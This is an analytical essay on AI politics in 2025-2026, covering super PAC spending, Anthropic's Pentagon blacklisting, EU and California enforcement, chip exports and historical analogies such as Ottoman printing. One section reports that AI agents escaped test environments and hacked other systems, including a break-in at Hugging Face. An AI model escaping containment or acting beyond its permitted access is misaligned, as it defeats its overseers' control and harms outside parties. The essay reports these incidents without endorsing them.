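In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which many technology companies had wanted. The next month, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them.

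The industry was divided over how to regulate AI. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single national rulebook. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

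| Race in 2026 | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, over $4 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
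| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

More than a quarter of the money went on a single primary in New York. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. The network defeated Bores, who finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina the winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Stan puts Leading the Future's spending on that race at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*,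 counts nearly $4.1 million.

These defeats do not prove that the money had no effect. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, notes that Democrats won control of Congress, so many of the Republicans the networks backed might have lost anyway. But anger about data centres helped the Democrats, so AI money may have hurt candidates by drawing attention to the subject. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported before the vote that the super PACs were already changing their tactics because of a backlash in both parties. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

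The cryptocurrency industry, which spent about twice as much, shows how a lobby can look stronger than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its main network won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She thinks much of its leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it. Press barons also relied on politicians who overrated them, and politicians feared them less after Baldwin's victory in 1931. Congress may now fear the AI networks less too, although Leading the Future still has more than $20 million.

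### The company that refused the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the military wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

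After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws in March 2026. Trump banned its products across the government, and Hegseth told military contractors not to do business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts because the designations had separate legal grounds, and the courts ruled differently.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear a model shutting down in the middle of a military operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s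 blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering an appeal.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's models out of its own work, including work that contractors do for it, but for now it cannot stop those contractors from using the models elsewhere. The penalty is still serious, and Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But investors bought $81 billion of its shares eight weeks after the ruling. The satellite makers that gave way to Washington in the 1990s had no such alternative, since they needed export licences and government orders. The Pentagon still has access to AI despite Anthropic's refusal, because it also gave contracts to OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025. The Economist notes that Altman and Musk have been more enthusiastic than Amodei about military work.

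### Brussels and Sacramento

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine the companies that make them. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). Legally, this is the broadest veto over AI that any government described here holds, because it also covers foreign companies.

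The Commission has barely begun to use it. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including tests on unreleased models. If a court agreed, the Commission would have strong powers over what companies sell but much weaker ones over what they do in their laboratories. Companies have also influenced the law's timetable. In November 2025, after complaints from industry, the Commission proposed delaying its rules on high-risk uses of AI.

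In the United States, the states have written most of the rules for frontier AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, reported the state's claim that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The court had not ruled by early December.

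American railways also faced state laws before Congress passed a national one in 1887. AI companies are trying to get a national law first, while they can still influence it. California's lawsuit does not depend on whether they succeed, since a national law on testing would not necessarily protect a company from claims for past harm.

### Who controls the chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). It kept about 56 cents of every dollar it took in, which a seller can do only if its customers have few alternatives. Nvidia also invests in its customers, and in 2025 it agreed to put up to $10 billion into Anthropic.

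Nvidia's influence is clearest in its chip sales to China. The US government restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, and in April 2025 it extended the limits to the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person. The government allowed H20 sales again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, if the government got 25 percent. Nvidia got much of what it wanted, but it had to agree to pay the US government, which could still refuse. The Chinese government could also refuse the chips, and in 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying the H20.

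A supplier has a veto only if its customers cannot buy elsewhere. Google makes its own AI chips and sells access to them, so Nvidia could not stop Google or its customers by refusing to sell them chips. Nvidia also depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips.

China proposed its own export controls in October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of restricted models overseas. It does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website or an app, and it exempts technology that companies have already published. Exempting published technology seems realistic, because the American government struggled in the 1990s to control encryption software once people had copied it.

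The two governments have also begun to discuss limits with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that promise. The two presidents did the negotiating, although companies from both countries had strong interests in the outcome.

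### Authors, publishers and the courts

Some older industries have gone to court against AI companies. The largest settlement so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in 2024 over the use of books to train Anthropic's models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission. But he found that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping a library of millions of pirated copies, and he let that part of the claim go to trial.

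Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The sum was huge for a copyright case but less than 2 percent of what the company later raised by selling shares. Authors and publishers got compensation for past piracy but not the right to refuse the use of their books in training. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court sided with Meta in a similar case but suggested that authors might win with better evidence that AI was harming their sales. The law is therefore unsettled, and an appeals court may yet strengthen publishers' position.

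In 2025 Britain's House of Lords voted several times for an amendment by Baroness Kidron, a film director, that would have made AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they used. The Commons rejected it each time, and the Lords gave way in June. Before 1911 they could have blocked the whole bill. Writers and musicians had plenty of sympathy in the Lords, but the Commons had the power to decide, and the government there wanted AI investment.

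### Researchers inside the companies

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers also fear that messages about the dismissals have discouraged others at OpenAI from disagreeing openly about safety.

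The two accounts overlap, since the researchers may have broken a rule about sensitive information while doing work the company had asked them to do. Outsiders cannot judge whether the rule was reasonable without seeing what the researchers shared. Either way, the company decided what its staff could tell an outside evaluator, and the researchers could not overrule it.

OpenAI's staff had much more power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Nearly the whole staff is much harder to replace than three people. It probably also mattered that the staff wanted their chief executive back and that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Employees have not yet shown that they could do the same against management.

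Researchers outside companies have less bargaining power than they once did. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites figures showing that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago. In 2021, industry's models were on average 29 times larger than universities' models. University scientists can still criticise a company, but they often have to ask it for access to its models first.

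### Voters and workers

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. The industry lost nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). Stan puts the industry's defeats at 40, and Capital B reports that the one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and fewer seem to have been motivated by what the computers would do. These votes act as a veto, because a data centre needs land, power and usually local permission. But each vote covers only one place, and the company can often apply somewhere else.

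Workers have had less success getting legislators' attention. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected more than 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used software to find speeches about AI and work, and an AI model to label what each speaker thought AI would do and what governments should do about it. They then compared party families, allowing for differences between countries and years.

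Speeches on AI and work became more common but still made up less than 1 percent of all speeches in 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were about promoting and investing in AI, 21.8 percent were about regulating or restricting it, and 20.6 percent were about training. Only 2.3 percent were about compensating people who lose out. Conservative, liberal and radical right parties mostly saw AI as an opportunity, although earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Social democrats saw threats and opportunities about equally but still leaned towards adoption. The radical left was the strongest supporter of restrictions, and the greens were evenly divided. Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to favour promoting AI.

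Speeches are weak evidence of what parliaments will do, since legislators can talk about investment and vote for safeguards. The tiny share devoted to compensation may reflect timing, because most governments started paying the unemployed only after many people had lost their jobs. The study does show that few legislators outside the left speak for workers on this subject. The local votes on data centres went almost entirely the other way, perhaps because households that expect higher electricity bills next year are easier to organise than workers who might lose their jobs in five years.

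### How Leung's predictions turned out

When Leung predicted the politics of American AI in 2019, Congress had held about eight hearings on the subject, the first in 2016. The table breaks her forecast into separate claims.

| Prediction from 2019 | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The state will use export controls to keep AI from rivals, above all China | Chip controls since 2022 | Came true |
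| Controls will work poorly on software | A federal rule on exporting trained models lasted only from January to May 2025 | Came true |
| Controls will anger firms and scientists | Huang called the chip controls a failure | Came true for firms |
| The state will press AI companies to serve defence | The blacklisting of Anthropic | Came true |
| Firms will divide into willing and unwilling sellers | Anthropic refused two uses; its rivals kept their contracts | Partly true |
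| The willing sellers will mostly be less visible firms | OpenAI, Google and xAI all took Pentagon contracts | Failed |
| Researchers will lose influence | OpenAI's dismissals; no recent success like the Google protest | Probably true, but hard to measure |
| Laws will limit researchers' travel and what they publish | A brief campaign against Chinese students' visas, and no general review of papers | Mostly failed so far |
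| Legislation will constrain firms more and more | New laws in Europe, California and New York, but no general federal law | True, but vague |
| Some firms will face criticism from the public and their staff | Many examples | Too vague to judge |

She predicted what the government would want better than how companies and scientists would respond. Her prediction about export controls was also less bold than it looks, because the Commerce Department had asked for comments on controlling AI exports in November 2018, months before she finished the thesis. She expected the controls to apply to AI technology and knowledge, but the ones that lasted were on chips, which she had left out of her cases. The chip controls have slowed Chinese companies but not stopped them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that came close to the best American ones.

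Leung's idea that well-known companies would avoid military work came from 2018, when Google dropped Project Maven after staff protests. She also described Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google largely abandoned that year after its privacy team objected. Leung suspected that both victories were exceptions, and she was probably right, since Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Despite that suspicion, she expected public opinion to keep famous companies away from the Pentagon. That forecast was wrong, because a company could sell to the armed forces and keep its customers.

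Anthropic does not fit either of her groups. It took a Pentagon contract, refused to allow two uses, and accepted being blacklisted. A more careful version of her prediction would be that companies disagree about the terms of working with the military.

The forecast about researchers is the hardest to score, because university scientists and company employees have fared differently. University scientists have clearly lost ground, as shown by how many new graduates now go into industry. Employees with rare skills are much better paid, but there is little sign that this has given them a say in policy. The legal limits she expected have mostly not arrived. In May 2025 the State Department said it would cancel the visas of Chinese students in sensitive fields, but by August Trump was talking of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. Companies restrict publication more than the law does, by keeping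 their best methods secret.

### How the four views score

The view that the state takes control in the end fits these two years best. It predicted that governments would act first on exports and military use and later on safety and market power, which is roughly what happened in the United States. It also predicted that companies would help write their own rules, as Anthropic tried to do. Only governments blacklisted a company, decided which chips Nvidia could sell to China, or gained the power to remove a model from the European market. But no single state was in control. California's laws survived an attempt in Congress to ban them, a federal judge blocked part of what the president and the Pentagon wanted, and Washington gave up some of its control over chips for a share of the proceeds. The outcome of Anthropic's defiance is also still unknown. If the company keeps its conditions and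 prospers for several more years, that will be strong evidence against the view.

The view that incumbents decide comes a close second, and much of the same evidence supports it. On this view, fear of each other would keep the United States and China from holding AI back, and rulers would prefer AI in a form they could control. The Chinese draft on exports fits this well, as does the finding that governing parties promote AI more than opposition parties do. The European Union has few frontier AI companies and the broadest powers over them, which fits the view's prediction for governments that get little of the profit. The view fits the American elections less well, since the party in power lost Congress partly because it had seemed too friendly to data centres. An elite that could foresee threats to its position, as the rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model do, might have kept its distance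 from them.

Political power has not yet moved to the owners of the productive asset. Nvidia and Anthropic are among the most valuable companies in the world, but the AI industry could not get Congress to ban state laws, and most of the candidates it backed in close races lost. This counts against the view that power follows ownership, though it may be too early to judge, since landowners governed Britain for about sixty years after industry had overtaken farming. The view also requires the new owners to act together, and in New York two groups of them spent $23 million against each other. Supporters could reply that companies do not need to win elections if legislators want AI investment anyway, and speeches in 33 parliaments suggest that most legislators do.

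The view that power comes from being needed explains the smaller conflicts well. Nvidia could bargain with a president because AI companies need its chips. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff could bring back their chief executive, but three safety researchers could not keep their jobs. Its main forecast for AI, that voters will lose influence as machines replace workers and soldiers, has not begun to come true. Voters affected AI more in November 2026 than in any earlier election, but they did so where the industry still depends on them, for land, water and electricity. A company that loses a vote in one county can look for another, or build abroad, as oil companies once sent their tankers to a different port. The 40 defeats will matter most if other places copy them and the industry runs out of places to build.

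## Whether a few cases can support a forecast

The four views draw on perhaps a dozen histories, most of them British, German or American. A sceptic has good reasons to distrust a forecast built on so few cases. Writers picked many of the cases for their drama, technology was never the only thing changing, some of the cases are not independent of one another, and AI differs from every earlier technology.

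### Elites that nobody writes about

Cannadine could write a book about the decline and fall of the British aristocracy only because it declined. Historians have less to explain when an elite gets through a new technology without much trouble, so the cases they write about can make elites seem more likely to fall than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new technologies threatened 40 ruling elites and that 10 of them lost power within fifty years. Suppose also that historians wrote well-known books about 9 of the 10 that fell, but only 6 of the 30 that survived.

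| | Lost power | Kept power | Share that lost power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All threatened elites | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Elites in well-known books | 9 | 6 | 60% |

If historians cover 90 percent of the cases in which a threatened elite falls but only 20 percent of those in which it survives, a reader could think that such elites usually fall, even if every book is accurate. A reader who knew the real rates could correct for this, but nobody knows them. The bias makes falls look too common, so a forecast for AI should give today's officeholders a slightly better chance of keeping their places.

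The best way to avoid choosing cases by their outcome is to pick the technologies first and then look up what happened to the elites. Leung did something like this, scoring seven technologies before studying three. The Economist also began with a list of 11 waves of technology, but then looked only at the people who had gained most from each. Not every elite in this report's cases fell, since the Junkers kept their posts for decades after Germany industrialised. But none of the cases involves a technology that an old regime kept out for centuries.

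### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

The printing press is the best-known candidate. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by the 1450s, and by 1480 western Europe had more than 110 presses. Muslims in Istanbul wrote Ottoman Turkish in Arabic script, and the first press to print it there opened in the late 1720s.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) attributes the Ottomans' delay in allowing printing in Arabic script to the sultans' dependence on religious scholars. These scholars told Muslims that the sultan had a right to rule and collect taxes. People believed them partly because they controlled learning, which passed by word of mouth from teacher to student. Printed books would have let people learn without the scholars.

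Suppose a sultan collects 20 percent of an output of 100 (the numbers here are invented). Unrestricted printing raises output to 110 but weakens the scholars, so he can collect only 15 percent, and his revenue falls from 20 to 16.5. If he allows printing only in scripts that most Muslims cannot read, output might rise to 102 without hurting the scholars, and he would collect 20.4. Jewish printers did open a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s.

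The sultans adopted firearms quickly, which suggests they didn't dislike new technology in general. Guns increased both the empire's wealth and the army's ability to make people pay taxes. European rulers had less reason to fear the press because they depended less on the Church, and a printer in trouble with one prince could move to another's territory. Coşgel and colleagues think the sultans relaxed their restrictions on printing once powerful provincial families had also begun to support them. Their explanation resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's, but in theirs the technology threatens the ruler's supporters before it threatens the ruler.

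The Ottoman ban on printing may be a myth. Many books say that Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in 1485 and that his son renewed the order in 1515. According to Blair (2023), the historian Kathryn Schwartz traced this claim to André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence when he published it in 1584. Schwartz found only two decrees by sultans about printing, neither of which banned it. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who sold Arabic books, and the other, from 1727, authorised İbrahim Müteferrika's press in Istanbul. Coşgel and colleagues also doubted the 1485 order, but they inferred that printing had been severely restricted in some way from the 1727 decree, which promised that it would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden".

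There may also have been few buyers for printed books. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) cites a Frenchman who saw an Istanbul bookseller fail to sell a handsome printed copy of a famous medical text, though handwritten copies cost far more. A press in Rome had printed that book and two others in Arabic in the 1590s, and an eighteenth-century inventory still listed 3,906 unsold copies of the three. Scribes and students copied enough manuscripts for most readers. But Sabev also quotes travellers and a Jewish book collector who reported that printers in Istanbul could not use Arabic type, so there may well have been an unwritten rule against it.

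Müteferrika's press and its successors published only 33 books in the eighteenth century, which fits the account in Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* of a press that arrived by chance in a place unready for it. But the state did not let them print religious books, which were probably the ones most people wanted, so we can't tell from Müteferrika's sales whether the place was unready.

Some religious scholars also supported the press. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, found that judges checked Müteferrika's texts for errors, that senior scholars revived the press after he died, and that one of them became director of the state printing house in 1831. This looks like an old elite taking charge of a technology that might have weakened it. These findings don't show what scholars wanted two centuries earlier.

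Coşgel and colleagues add that the sultans feared what printing had done to the Catholic Church. The Reformation began in 1517, after both supposed bans, so this fear could explain why restrictions lasted but not why they started.

Ottoman sultans seem likely to have restricted printing in Arabic type, but a ban on pain of death seems unlikely. Whether the case belongs in the invented table depends on why printing was delayed. If sultans held back a technology that many people wanted, the Ottoman elite survived a threat to its power, and most lists of technological revolutions leave out this case. If few people wanted printing, it did not threaten the elite and the case should not count. Schwartz, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), complained that even scholars who doubt the ban expect that print would have revolutionised Ottoman society.

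### Wars, taxes and votes

Cheap grain, wider voting rights, death duties and a world war all hurt British landowners within about fifty years. With only one class in one country to study, no calculation can show how much each contributed to their decline.

A study that could do so would need many places that the technology affected unequally, for reasons unconnected with politics, and records of who held power in each before and after. One such study could compare wheat counties with grazing counties. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that landowners held 80 percent of the seats in both groups in 1868, but by 1900 held 50 percent in the grazing counties and 35 percent in the wheat counties. National changes could explain the 30-point fall that both groups share, and cheap grain could explain the extra 15 points in the wheat counties. That estimate would be wrong if the wheat counties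 had more farm labourers, because their landowners would then have lost more seats after the 1884 extension of the vote. The researcher would have to compare counties with similar numbers of new voters.

Technology also caused some of the changes that came with it. Railways made mass armies possible, so a study that controlled for war would also remove part of the effect of railways.

Researchers have tested single steps in this way, such as the effect of cheap grain on land values, but not the whole path from a new technology to elites losing office. For AI, they could compare American counties with and without data centres. Comparing countries will be harder because AI has reached most of them within a few years.

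Until such studies exist, it is safer to assume that technology alone removes fewer elites than the histories suggest. Extending the vote was one of the main forces that came with industrialisation, but it can add few new voters in today's democracies, where nearly all adults can already vote. This also favours the people now in office.

### How many separate cases there are

The cases are not independent of one another. The repeal of the Corn Laws counts as a victory for the cotton masters and a defeat for the landowners, but it was a single event. Lloyd George appears in two cases, since he fought the peers in 1909 and mocked Northcliffe ten years later. Cases outside Britain also influenced each other, as when Japan modelled its constitution on Prussia's.

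Statisticians have a formula for how many independent cases a group of related ones is worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases and r is how correlated their outcomes are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If r is 0.5, three British cases count as 1.5 independent ones. Ten would count as about 1.8, and no number would count as more than 2. Nobody can measure r for the fates of elites, so the formula is only a reason not to treat every case as independent evidence. Dependence should make the forecaster less confident, but it does not shift the forecast in either direction.

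One advantage of related cases is that they can rule out some explanations. Mill owners got Parliament to cut the grain tariff in 1846 but could not stop it from limiting working hours in 1847. The same MPs voted on both, so a change in the electorate or constitution cannot explain the different results.

### What is different about AI

In an earlier invented example, a new sector growing by 5 percent a year took about sixty years to overtake the old fortunes. At 50 percent a year, it would have taken about six, the length of one US Senate term. Faster growth therefore suggests a wider gap between wealth and political office, because AI owners would gain influence quickly while elections and lawmaking moved no faster than before. It also leaves less time for absorption through marriages and titles, although a pension fund can buy shares in a listed AI company in a morning.

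Many of the leading companies were rich and well connected before the recent AI boom. Jedlička notes that a few dominant technology firms, including Google's owner, control leading AI research, and that fortunes from the internet boom helped fund newcomers such as OpenAI. The economic base is therefore more likely to change without much change in who owns it. Anthropic, which is only a few years old, is the main reason for doubt.

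Governments are also bigger than they were in the age of railways, and they act faster. The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while Congress took decades to regulate the railways. This supports the view that the state will take control. But it also matters who controls a technology at the start, and private companies have led the development of AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning.

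The last difference is the hardest to fit into any of the four views. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that earlier revolutions mostly replaced physical labour, while AI replaces writing and reasoning and can make decisions without human intervention. Professionals gained much of the influence that British aristocrats lost. If AI does the work of professionals, there may be no similar class to take over, which would leave more power with whoever commands the systems. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI systems themselves as actors in society, whose effects nobody can trace fully to any one person. All four views assume that some group of people ends up in charge, so all four forecasts become less likely as AI systems act more on their own.

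### What scholars say about analogies

Scholars have argued most about the comparison with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use it and defends it even though the two technologies are very different. A failed policy can be a useful warning. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put nuclear technology under international control. According to one of the reviewed works, the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. An AI treaty that froze one country's advantage would probably meet the same objection. Hatz also thinks that bold proposals from the past make bold proposals for AI easier to discuss. But she reports that there is only one nuclear history and no way to rerun it, and adds that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

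*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also defends comparing cases because it is a standard method in law, economics and public health, but acknowledges that no two situations are entirely parallel.

*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) is more critical, arguing that calling AI "the new printing press" is too vague to guide policy because it does not specify which property the two share. The paper separates structural consequences, which a technology's mechanism produces wherever people use it, from contingent ones, which depend on choices and institutions. The press could always make thousands of identical copies, but it helped to split the Catholic Church only because people translated the Bible and local princes protected the reformers. The Ottoman case supports this distinction, since Jewish and Armenian presses worked in Istanbul for more than two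 centuries without a comparable upheaval.

By this test, the ability of anyone who has a copy of a trained AI model to make another is structural, while who owns the chips and who may legally refuse to sell them are contingent. The question of who governs AI is therefore mostly contingent, so history is a weaker guide to it. Qadri and colleagues accept that people can dispute where the line between structural and contingent falls.

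Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, is more optimistic about precedent, arguing that societies eventually learned to govern every earlier disruption, from writing to the internet. This argument also has a selection problem, because scholars can study only disruptions that scholars survived.

### Mechanisms, counterexamples and signs

A mechanism can be worth knowing even if nobody can say how often it operates. The Ottoman case, whatever the truth about the ban, is a reason to ask which groups make a government seem legitimate and whether AI would weaken them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", look like an attempt to get the economic gain without weakening the government's legitimacy.

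Selection and dependence also matter much less when the claim is that something *always* happens, because one sound counterexample refutes such a claim, however a historian came to choose the example. The case of the cotton masters refutes the claim that the owners of the leading export industry always come to govern, and the spread of encryption refutes the claim that a determined state always keeps control of a technology it considers vital to security. Neither case shows how often such exceptions occur.

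The histories also suggest signs to watch, which are listed in the table. The first three come from tests Makrehchi proposed for telling whether AI still follows the old pattern.

| Sign | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight | Past delays are no guide to how fast power can move |
| Harm from AI grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it | Governments are losing control, whatever the law allows |
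| Courts, schools and labour markets adapt within years | AI still resembles earlier technologies |
| AI owners win elections in numbers, without a politician to appoint them | Power is following the productive asset |
| A government accepts a company's conditions because it cannot replace the company's systems | Power is going to whoever is needed |
| A strict AI law that the industry fought survives a change of government | The state is taking control |

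Anyone using such a list should set dates and numbers for it beforehand, such as how many AI owners in Congress by 2032 would count, because nobody could score Leung's vaguest predictions.
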